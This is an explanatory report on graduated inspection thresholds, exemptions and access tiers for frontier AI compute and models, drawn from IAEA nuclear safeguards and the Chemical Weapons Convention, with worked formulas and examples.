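# Graduated audit thresholds and access tiers for frontier AI compute and models

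## What a graduated inspection scheme does

A graduated inspection scheme matches the amount of checking to the risk a holder poses. The holder may be a state, a company or a single site with uranium, toxic chemicals or computer chips. Those who hold very little have few or no obligations. Those who hold more must report their holdings and accept inspections, and the largest holders face frequent inspections by inspectors with broad rights. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grades its checks on nuclear material this way, as does the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons for chemicals that could be used as weapons. As of December 2026, there is no international inspectorate for AI. There are some national and state laws, a number of company pledges and a larger number of proposals.

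A threshold is the measured amount at which a duty begins or an exemption ends. A tier is the band between two thresholds, within which every holder has the same duties and inspectors have the same rights. A declaration is a holder's formal statement of what it has and does, which inspectors then check. An exemption releases a declared holding from some or all duties for as long as it meets set conditions.

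### Why inspectorates do not treat holders alike

The IAEA has only about 350 inspectors for the whole world, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. In 2023 they spent more than 14,000 calendar days at over 1,300 sites, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Dividing that time evenly would give each site about eleven days a year, whether it was a laboratory with a few grams of uranium or a plant that enriches it by the tonne. To extend its inspectors' coverage, the agency also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

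More money is unlikely to solve this soon. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* plans for zero nominal growth, so the IAEA's budget would stay the same in euros while prices rise. The regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million for all the agency's work. The EU has warned that a run of such budgets amounts to real cuts. Meanwhile, the IAEA's safeguards department describes a growing workload in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026).

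Domestic regulators have the same problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, concludes in its *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections Toolkit* that inspectors cannot effectively cover everyone in any field, even where the law demands full enforcement of every rule. An inspectorate can leave the choice of whom to visit to chance and scheduling, or it can select openly by risk. The OECD wants legislation to allow, and preferably require, open selection by risk.

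Inspection also takes up the inspected party's staff time and interrupts its work, and much of this burden falls on firms that have done nothing wrong. In 2004, Britain's chancellor asked the businessman Philip Hampton to review how regulators inspect and enforce. According to the National Audit Office's *Regulatory Quality* (2008), his March 2005 report aimed to reduce the burden on business and urged regulators to become more risk-based.

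Risk here follows the OECD's definition, the likelihood of a harmful event combined with the severity of its consequences. The OECD warns against confusing high risk with a high likelihood of violation. A careless firm with a tiny stock may break rules every month without endangering anyone, while a very large stock may deserve close attention even at a careful firm that never breaks a rule, because a single failure there would be grave. The main argument for sparing small holdings is that a small stock usually limits the possible harm.

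The OECD would have inspectors weigh several factors, including the holder's size, the danger inherent in the activity, the location and the population nearby, and the holder's record. It also allows for a minimum frequency of visits that risk scores alone would not justify, since supervision loses credibility if some holders know that nobody will ever come. Occasional visits to low-risk firms also let a regulator see how a market is changing.

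### Coverage, intensity and access

Anyone designing an inspection scheme has to decide whom it covers, how often and how thoroughly inspectors check each holder, and what they may see.

Thresholds and exemptions mostly determine what a scheme covers, but a duty to declare can reach much further than a liability to inspection. Under the chemical weapons rules, most but not all declared industrial facilities are eligible for international inspection, according to guidance from DESNZ, the energy department that administers the rules in the UK. The broader duty to declare requires some paperwork but shows the inspectorate which facilities exist. For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a reporting system that would at first apply only to large training runs, to avoid undue burden on smaller entities. This is a proposal under discussion among computer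 scientists, and the board's members present it as their own assessment, independent of the UN.

The intensity of inspection includes how many visits inspectors make, how long they stay, how much notice they give and what they do on arrival. Checks range from light ones, such as reading a log remotely, to heavy ones, such as counting every item in a building. The OECD recommends that most inspections follow a risk-based plan and that only a minority respond to complaints. It advises against inspecting after every complaint, and recommends that officials first judge how credible the complaint is, how serious the alleged danger is and whether the holder has had problems before.

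Access is the hardest of these to settle for AI, because the information that proves compliance can also reveal things the holder has good reason to protect. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a monitor who wants to know whether a training run stayed below an agreed limit. The monitor might ask about chip inventories, the connections between chips, network traffic and the workload itself. It could also learn from the answers how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings serve national security. The usual compromise is managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits that protect secrets but still let them answer the question at issue.

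Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts access to its data, the missing data leaves doubt about compliance, and the other side demands more intrusive checks, which revives the fear of spying. He argues that better monitoring technology can make this worse, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also be used to infer unrelated information from the same records. His argument is based on arms-control history, and no AI agreement exists on which to test it.

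### What there is to inspect in AI

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the software that uses them. Developers train the model by feeding it enormous amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. One complete training process is called a training run. Afterward, the developer can run the model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference. Inference also uses computing power, and a popular model may run on many thousands of chips at once.

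The weights are the valuable result of training because anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without repeating the process. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that nobody can recall weights once they have left a provider's control. Even with the weights, an auditor has to learn much of what a model can do by testing it, because current techniques for understanding the inner workings of advanced models are, in the UN board's judgment, too weak to verify those workings reliably to another party.

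Training and inference both run on specialised chips, which operators install by the thousand in large data centres that need a lot of power and cooling. This physical bulk is why so many proposals start with hardware. The UN board notes that anyone can easily copy data and algorithms, while chips are countable objects that somebody has to buy, house and power. Supply is also concentrated, with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC making roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. However, a developer can avoid checks that depend on the hardware's location by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

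"Compute" is the field's word for computing power, and it covers two different quantities. One is the work done, counted in single arithmetical steps called floating-point operations, or FLOP. The other is the capacity installed, meaning the number and speed of the chips that a holder has. A formula connects them:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

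Suppose a company owns 10,000 Nvidia H100s, common AI chips that can each perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format widely used for training. If the chips run at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, they perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. A rival with 1,000 of the same chips running at the same speed reaches that total in 300 days. An inspector comparing the two companies would find a tenfold difference in chips but none in total operations. A third company that owned 10,000 chips and used them only for inference would have a large installed capacity but no training compute.

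The two measures also call for different evidence. Inspectors can establish installed capacity from purchase records and a walk through the building, but to establish the work done they need logs of how the chips ran, or devices that record it. Daley's reference case, a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, needs both kinds of evidence because the parties would declare every training run above a set quantity of computation, and a joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories.

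### Who could do the inspecting

Inspectors check sites and hardware, while auditors check models, safeguards and company practice, and few organizations today could do both.

National regulators are the most obvious candidates to run such a scheme, but their powers differ greatly. The EU's AI Act and a Californian law impose binding duties on developers, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. No US federal law obliges AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian daily *Delo*. The Super Intelligence Force that President Trump set up is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security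 Institute, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

China has ample legal power over its companies but, according to Delo, no single body to use it. The cyberspace administration, the industry and science ministries, the national planning commission and other agencies share responsibility for AI, and some of them lack technical staff. Many of the best-qualified experts work at private research institutes, which cannot compel a company to give them access to its most advanced models or internal logs.

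Export-control authorities, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Commerce Department, already decide which foreign buyers may receive advanced chips. Their records would help an inspectorate find large holders abroad, but checking what lawful owners do with chips at home would be a new job for them. Cloud companies, which rent out computing capacity, could do some of that checking. The UN board describes a proposed reporting system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm the notice before releasing the capacity.

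Private auditors will soon have a larger role in the United States under voluntary commitments. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia told the White House on 3 December 2026 that they would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement. An auditor hired by the company it inspects depends on that company for both its fee and its access, unless an outside rule guarantees them. The September accord behind these promises contains no such rule for regulators. Delo notes that it neither requires that regulators be notified nor sets reporting deadlines.

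No treaty body for AI exists. Daley's jointly governed secretariat is a thought experiment, and he expects that laboratories, cloud providers, chip makers, export-control authorities and intelligence agencies would carry out much of any real agreement, each with its own secrets and incentives. The closest things to an international commitment are looser. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed independent assessments in a call issued from Paris on 9 November 2026, but that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions. The UN offers a forum for coordination, but Biometric Update considers it unsettled who would have the power to enforce anything.

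### Missing a violation and burdening the harmless

An inspectorate can go wrong by missing a violation or by burdening a harmless holder of compute or models. The burden may be a false alarm, in which inspectors suspect a holder who has complied, or just the forms and visits required of a holder who was never going to cause trouble. Lowering a threshold reduces missed violations but increases the burden on harmless holders.

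Suppose that 1,000 companies hold AI chips and ten are breaking the rules, including eight of the 100 largest holders. An inspection catches a violator nine times in ten and wrongly flags one compliant company in twenty.

| Policy | Inspections | Violators caught | Violators missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect all 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 1 | about 50 |
| Inspect the 100 largest | 100 | about 7 | about 3 | about 5 |

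Exempting small entities avoids 900 inspections and about 45 false alarms, but misses about two more violators. That tradeoff is well worth making if each missed violation is a late form, but it may be a very bad one if a missed violation is a dangerous model whose weights are then copied around the world. The result also depends on violators being mostly large, and violators who know the threshold have a strong incentive to stay below it.

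Nuclear inspection offers an example of an exemption that went too far. In 1974 the IAEA standardised simplified rules for states with little or no nuclear material, and in 2005 its governing board decided that the original version was a weakness. In 2024, 15 states were still under that version, and the IAEA drew no conclusion about any of them because it could not obtain enough evidence to say credibly whether any had committed a violation.

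The opposite error has already occurred in AI, although the case concerned access to models, not inspection. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' use of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports.

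A false alarm can end with an apology and a closed file, but Daley observes that detecting a forbidden training run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. This is a reason to tolerate more false alarms at the top of the scale than at the bottom, where a missed violation would do less damage.

How many of either to tolerate is a political decision, and governments have failed to agree on it before. By early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspections would reduce that doubt but also give inspectors a chance to spy. Daley writes that neither number came from a technical expert. The negotiators never agreed on a complete ban, and the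 treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which needed intrusive inspection. Daley expects any compute threshold to cause a similar dispute over how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon.

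## How nuclear inspection is graded

The IAEA inspects nuclear material under agreements with individual states. Most of these follow the IAEA template *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards (the agency's term for its checks) on all nuclear material in peaceful use. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such duty, but they volunteer civilian material and facilities, and the agency selects some of these to inspect.

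Safeguards under INFCIRC/153 aim to detect in good time any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material to explosives or unknown purposes, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. They rely mostly on bookkeeping. The IAEA divides a plant into material balance areas, and the operator records what enters each area, what leaves it and what remains. Suppose an area starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. The books then show 1,020 kg. If the year-end count finds only 1,018 kg, the other 2 kg is "material unaccounted for", which may come from measurement error, an unrecorded loss or theft. Inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports, take their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check that nothing has moved between visits.

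### How much material matters, and how soon

The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The current edition (IAEA, 2022) sets it at 8 kg for plutonium, which reactors produce from uranium. INFCIRC/153 gives no number for a significant quantity.

For uranium, the significant quantity depends on enrichment, the share of isotopes that sustain a chain reaction, chiefly uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. For highly enriched uranium, at 20 per cent or more, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. Below 20 per cent, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material would need further enrichment before use in a bomb. The glossary also expresses this as 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium,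 the leftover from enrichment. For thorium, which a reactor can turn into another bomb material, the significant quantity is 20 tonnes.

These quantities allow for material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so they differ from critical masses, the amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction. Whether any amount of training compute marks a comparable point is disputed.

The time available for detection depends on how much work is still needed to turn the diverted material into a bomb. When the IAEA estimates this conversion time, it assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its processes and assembled every non-nuclear part. The estimate excludes transport and final assembly. The agency derived detection goals of one month, three months and one year from these conversion times.

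| Material diverted | Estimated conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

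A tonne of natural uranium and a few kilograms of plutonium metal need different inspection schedules even when neither amounts to a significant quantity.

### What a state may exempt

The inspection rules of INFCIRC/153 do not cover mining or ore processing. The full procedures apply once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. From that point they cover every gram unless the state asks for an exemption, which the IAEA must grant if the material meets the conditions.

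Paragraph 36 allows exemptions based on use for gram quantities inside measuring instruments and for recoverable material in non-nuclear products such as alloys and ceramics. It also covers plutonium that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, which the agency does not class as directly usable in a bomb.

Paragraph 37 exempts material by quantity. Plutonium and enriched uranium share a single allowance of 1 kg for the whole state, with each material weighted as follows:

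- Plutonium counts at its full weight.
- Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, which is roughly the weight of uranium-235 in it.
- Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment.

A state that holds only uranium enriched to 4 per cent, a typical grade for power reactors, could thus exempt 125 kg of it, because 125 × 5 × 0.04² = 1. At 1 per cent enrichment it could exempt two tonnes, but just below 20 per cent it could exempt only about 5 kg. The two uranium formulas give the same answer at 20 per cent, so a holder gains nothing by keeping its material slightly below that level.

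Natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium have allowances of their own. The table compares the limits with the significant quantities.

| Material | Most a state may exempt | Significant quantity | Limit as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 8 kg | One eighth |
| Highly enriched uranium | 1 kg of uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One twenty-fifth |
| Uranium at 4% enrichment | 125 kg, containing 5 kg of uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One fifteenth |
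| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | All of it |
| Depleted uranium, 0.5% or below | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | All of it |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | All of it |

The margin is wide for the materials closest to use in a bomb, but there is none for those furthest from it. A state could exempt a full significant quantity of natural uranium and use its depleted uranium and thorium allowances at the same time. This is tolerable because these materials are of no use in a bomb until someone enriches them or irradiates them in a reactor, and any declared plant that could do either would itself be under safeguards. Those safeguards offer less reassurance if the state also has a secret plant.

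The limits apply to the state's total exempted stock at any one time. Twenty laboratories with 100 g of plutonium each could not all claim exemption, because together they would have 2 kg.

Under paragraph 38, an exemption lapses and safeguards apply again if the holder is going to store or process exempted material together with safeguarded material. Once the two are mixed, an inspector can't tell which material is missing, so the holder could blame a shortage on the exempt part. The state's accounts record this as an addition to the safeguarded inventory, called "de-exemption". States that have accepted the agency's Additional Protocol, a later agreement with wider powers, must also report the amount, use and location of most exempted material.

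### The effective kilogram and the ceiling on inspections

Above the exemption limits, INFCIRC/153 sets a ceiling on how much routine inspection each kind of facility may face. The ceilings depend on a weighted unit called the effective kilogram, which lets the agency compare materials of different sensitivity:

- plutonium: weight in kilograms
- uranium at 1 per cent enrichment or above: weight × enrichment²
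- uranium between 0.5 and 1 per cent, including natural uranium: weight × 0.0001
- depleted uranium at 0.5 per cent or below, and thorium: weight × 0.00005

Squaring the enrichment makes the more sensitive material count for much more. A kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium contains 22.5 times as much uranium-235 as a kilogram at 4 per cent, but counts for about 500 times as many effective kilograms (0.81 against 0.0016).

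Paragraph 79 limits the agency to one routine inspection a year at any facility with up to five effective kilograms. The facility's figure is its stock or its annual throughput, whichever is greater, so a plant with high throughput cannot qualify by keeping its stock low. The limit can be compared with the significant quantity, the agency's measure of enough material for one bomb. Five effective kilograms is 5 kg of plutonium (about 0.6 significant quantities), a little over three tonnes of 4 per cent enriched uranium (about 1.7), or 50 tonnes of natural uranium (about 5). A plutonium laboratory therefore leaves the lightest tier before it has one significant quantity, while a natural uranium store can hold five and stay in it.

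Paragraph 80 sets the ceilings for larger facilities. An inspector-day is one inspector with access to a facility for up to eight hours, and 300 inspector-days make an inspector-year. E is the facility's stock or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater.

| Facility above five effective kilograms | Yearly ceiling on routine inspection |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 inspector-days |
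| Other facility with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E inspector-days, or 450 if that is more |
| Any other facility | 100 + 0.4 × E inspector-days |

A fuel factory that handles 100 tonnes of uranium a year at 4 per cent enrichment has 100,000 kg × 0.04², or 160 effective kilograms, so its ceiling is 100 + 0.4 × 160 = 164 inspector-days a year. A factory with 160 kg of plutonium also has 160 effective kilograms, but its ceiling is 450 inspector-days a year. The formula for plutonium gives 30 × √160, or about 379, so the 450-day minimum applies.

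Because of the square root, the ceiling rises more slowly than the stock at very large plutonium plants. Doubling the stock from 400 to 800 effective kilograms raises the ceiling from 600 to about 849 inspector-days. This makes some sense for an inspectorate, since much of the work, such as checking records and calibrating instruments, does not double with the stock, but the possible harm from a theft is no smaller at a larger plant.

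Unlike the exemption formulas, the ceilings have a sharp step. A factory with 100 tonnes of uranium at exactly 5 per cent enrichment has a ceiling of 200 inspector-days. At 5.1 per cent, it falls into the stricter category and its ceiling is about 484. Designers of a scheme for AI would face the same choice between a smooth scale, which is harder to explain, and a simple threshold, which gives holders a reason to stay just below it.

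The agency may inspect less than the ceiling allows. Paragraph 78 requires it to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed. The agency decides how much of its allowance to use by considering the form of the material, the quality of the state's own accounting and the state's ties with other countries' nuclear industries. The allowance for reactors and sealed stores is a total for the state, so a state with six reactors would have a total of 300 inspector-days, which the agency may divide unevenly among them. A state that thinks too much of the inspection effort falls on one facility can ask for consultations.

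The notice required for inspections is graded in the same way. The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and at least a week's notice at most other places. Under paragraph 84, it may also carry out some randomly selected routine inspections at the larger facilities without notice.

### Grading the whole state

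Until the early 2000s, the agency planned its work mainly facility by facility. Its Safeguards Criteria, developed between 1988 and 1995, set what inspectors should do and how often, depending on the type of facility and the amount and type of material. The agency assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, so it inspected identical reactors in different countries in much the same way.

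Under this approach, a state could pass every check at its declared plants while building something else elsewhere. In the early 1990s the agency discovered undeclared material and activities in some states with full agreements. It has since begun planning its checks for each state as a whole. Analysts identify the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain one significant quantity in metal form. For example, a state could divert spent fuel from a declared store, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared plant and turn it into metal at a hidden site. The agency then concentrates its checks on the steps that matter most. According to the IAEA, the analysis involves no judgment about whether the state intends to take any of these routes.

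The agency also considers six factors about the state, including its nuclear industry, its accounting system and how well it has cooperated. If a state has accepted the Additional Protocol and the agency finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Inspectors may then do less at some of the state's facilities.

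Planning inspections state by state makes better use of scarce inspectors, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can recalculate the inspection ceiling for a fuel factory, whereas the plans for individual states are internal IAEA documents. A government that suspects its neighbour is being inspected less strictly therefore has no formula to cite.

### Small quantities protocols

Many states have no nuclear industry and perhaps only a little uranium in a hospital or university. The IAEA applies simplified rules to these states through the small quantities protocol, a standard add-on to the safeguards agreement. Under the original version, a state qualified if its nuclear material stayed below the limits in paragraph 37 and none of it was in a facility. A facility is a reactor, a processing plant, a separate storage site or any other place that customarily uses more than one effective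 kilogram.

The original protocol suspended most of the agreement's detailed procedures. The state still had to report its imports and exports of nuclear material once a year, and to provide design information before it put material into a facility. It did not have to send an initial report of the material it already had, accept the appointment of inspectors or let them in. According to UN News' *UN atomic watchdog strengthens safeguards against diversion of nuclear material*, 76 states had such protocols in force in 2005.

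This arrangement had a logical flaw. The state was exempt because it had little material, but the exemption removed the means of finding out how much it had. In September 2005 the IAEA's board kept the protocol but revised it. The new text, which the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements in connection with the Treaty* (2006) reproduces, made three changes:

- A state with an existing or planned facility no longer qualifies.
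- The state must send an initial report of its nuclear material, and must provide design information as soon as it decides to build a facility.
- The agency may inspect.

The revised protocol keeps the rest of the detailed procedures suspended, so a state with a few kilograms of uranium still avoids most of the paperwork required of a state with power reactors. But it lets the agency verify that the state's holdings are small.

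The board also decided to approve only the new text from then on. It could not change protocols already in force without each state's consent, so some states still had the original version, with its exemption, nearly two decades later.

A state no longer qualifies for the revised protocol when its nuclear material exceeds the limits or when it decides to build a facility, whichever happens first. It must warn the agency in advance, and the suspended procedures then come into force. The second condition gives the agency the years of construction to plan how it will inspect the plant. Under the original text, the protocol lapsed only when nuclear material entered the building, so a state could decide on a reactor and build it while the protocol still applied.

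Saudi Arabia signed its safeguards agreement with the original version of the small quantities protocol in June 2005, three months before the IAEA's board changed the text. It later began building a small research reactor in Riyadh. In September 2023 it announced that it would give up the protocol, and in July 2024 it formally asked the IAEA to rescind it. The original terms did not require Saudi Arabia to do this until it was ready to bring in fuel.

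### Complementary access and managed access

Routine inspectors may visit only the strategic points that the IAEA and the state have agreed for each facility, and examine the records. INFCIRC/153 also provides for special inspections elsewhere, but the IAEA must first consult the state and get its agreement. If the state refuses, the matter goes to the IAEA's board. A request for a special inspection amounts to a public accusation. When the IAEA requested one at two sites in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

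After the discoveries of the early 1990s, the agency wanted a lighter way to look beyond the declared material. A committee of member states negotiated the text of a new protocol in 1996 and 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), compiled for a US national laboratory, covers the history of that negotiation. The board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997. It is voluntary, but a state that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines and every building on a nuclear site.

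The protocol also gives inspectors complementary access, the right to visit places outside the routine list. They may go anywhere on a nuclear site to check for undeclared material or activity. They may also visit other declared locations, such as mines or workshops that make enrichment equipment, though for most of these they may do so only to resolve a question or inconsistency. The protocol bars the agency from using these visits to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so the visits are selective and a state cannot predict them from a formula.

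The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice of complementary access. If inspectors are already on a site for another visit, they can ask to see any other place there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The notice must be in writing and give the reasons. Inspectors can look around, use radiation detectors and take environmental samples, often swipes of dust that can reveal traces of past work with uranium or plutonium. If a question has arisen about the state's declaration, the agency must normally let the state answer it before asking for access.

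Such visits could expose secrets, so Article 7 of the protocol lets a state ask for managed access to stop the spread of information useful for making weapons, to meet safety or security rules, or to protect commercial secrets. A host might cover a machine, switch off computer screens or agree on a route through the building. The limits must still let the agency do the work needed to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

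The idea of managed access is older than the protocol. INFCIRC/153 already let a state show sensitive design information to the agency on the state's own premises instead of sending copies to Vienna. A state could also ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step in a plant. Inspectors would then measure what entered and left that area, without needing to watch the process itself. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention applied managed access by name to challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another.

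Both older techniques suit cases where inspectors can answer their question without learning the secret. An inspector checking whether 50 kg of uranium is missing does not need to know how the enrichment machines work. Managed access is harder when the secret is the evidence inspectors need, for example when the design of an enrichment machine would show what grade of uranium the plant was built to produce.

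### Are the significant quantities too high?

The significant quantities for uranium date from the IAEA's first glossary in 1980 and have not changed since. Critics argue that a competent state could make a weapon with less material. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and designs have improved since 1945. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, a commentary for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Moore (2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because the department makes different assumptions about the adversary.

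The significant quantity is a planning figure for inspections. Moore also points out that it is not defined as the minimum needed for a bomb, or as roughly the amount in one bomb, though people often describe it in these ways. He argues that if a state could divert enough material for a weapon without triggering detection, the system arguably has a hole, which the agency should acknowledge and keep under review.

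The agency's glossary describes what the figure allows for but does not justify the numbers. Moore attributes their continued use to cost. He estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often, which an underfunded agency could not easily afford, and he says this makes any change politically charged among member states.

Lowering the significant quantity would add to inspectors' work, but Moore's account of the increase is too simple. The agency's inspection goal has separate parts for quantity and timeliness, and how often inspectors must visit depends largely on how fast someone could convert the material. A lower significant quantity would therefore mostly increase the work on each visit. Suppose a store has 100 sealed containers, each declared to hold 1 kg of plutonium. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container, inspectors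 must open 25 at random if eight are empty, and 44 if only four are. That is about three-quarters more work in the same number of visits, and at some facilities it could reach the ceilings in paragraph 80, which the agency cannot raise on its own.

A lower figure would also barely change who is covered, because the exemption limit for plutonium is already 1 kg, a quarter of the American figure. The dispute is about how small a theft inspectors should be able to detect.

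The timing goal is open to a similar objection. The agency estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, but its traditional goal was to detect the diversion within one month. Inspectors could meet that goal and still detect the diversion only after the components were finished. Monthly visits may still deter a state that fears being caught.

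At large plants that handle material in bulk, measurement error limits what inspectors can detect. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its accounts are accurate to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Halving the significant quantity would make that twenty, but would not make missing plutonium easier to detect. For that, the plant would need better instruments, more frequent stocktaking, or seals and cameras that show whether material has left the building.

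## How chemical inspection is graded

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all chemical weapons and also covers much of civilian industry, because many ingredients of poison gas are ordinary industrial goods. Since 1997 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, has checked that member states comply. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the OPCW's inspection force at about 100 international civil servants.

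The Verification Annex of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* contains the rules for industry, which are simpler than the nuclear formulas. The convention sorts chemicals into classes and gives each class thresholds in kilograms or tonnes a year, so a plant manager can look up most of a plant's duties in a table.

### Three schedules and a fourth class

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry uses them.

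Schedule 1 contains the nerve agents sarin and VX, mustard gas, the plant toxin ricin and a few of their immediate ingredients. To decide whether a chemical belongs there, states consider whether anyone has used or developed it as a weapon, whether it closely resembles such a weapon or is the last ingredient needed to make one, and whether it has any real peaceful use.

Schedule 2 covers chemicals that are toxic enough to serve as weapons, or important for making them, but that industry does not produce in large quantities. Part A lists three toxic chemicals, including the incapacitating agent BZ. Part B lists precursors, the ingredients someone could use to make a weapon. Schedule 3 chemicals may be produced on a very large scale. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

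The convention bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on the schedules. The schedules mainly determine who must report and whom inspectors may visit. States can therefore change them without reopening the ban, and in 2020 they added four groups of chemicals to Schedule 1, including the Novichok nerve agents. The tonnage thresholds for industry have not changed since the original 1993 text. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that the inspection rules have lasted because chemical weapons have changed so little.

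The fourth class, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that synthesise large amounts of organic chemicals that are not on any of the lists. According to the US *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the purpose of declaring these plants is to identify facilities that could produce chemical weapons or their precursors. A pesticide factory may have suitable equipment even if all its products are harmless. The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are found in many chemical weapons. Sites that produce only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

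The table shows the annual amounts that trigger each duty. The Schedule 2 amounts apply to production, processing and consumption, while those for Schedule 3 and the fourth class apply only to production.

| Class | Declaration above | Inspection above | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Yearly cap per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount at the state's main facility or for protective work; 100 g elsewhere | Same as for declaration | 72 hours for the first visit, then 24 | Set for each facility | None |
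| Schedule 2, BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours | Two |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours | Two |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours | Two |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes in total | 120 hours | 24 hours | Two |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes in total | 120 hours | 24 hours | Two |
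| Other organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes of one chemical | 120 hours | 24 hours | Two |

Inspectors and the host can agree to extend a visit to a plant in Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or the fourth class.

Inspectors' rights also weaken further down the table. At a Schedule 2 plant, they are entitled to see the records they need to rule out diversion. At a Schedule 3 plant, they see records only if the host agrees that this would help, and at a plant in the fourth class, the host may limit access even to the production area. Sites further down the table also report less detail. A Schedule 2 site reports exact amounts of each chemical, a Schedule 3 site reports a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, and a site in the fourth class does not have to name its chemicals.

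### Limits and exemptions in Schedule 1

The treaty limits activity involving Schedule 1 chemicals as well as requiring reports on it. A state may have these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, and may never hold more than one tonne in total. Most production must take place at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres and the larger vessels together may not exceed 500 litres. The equipment limits make inspection easier because an inspector can measure a vessel directly but has to reconstruct past output from records.

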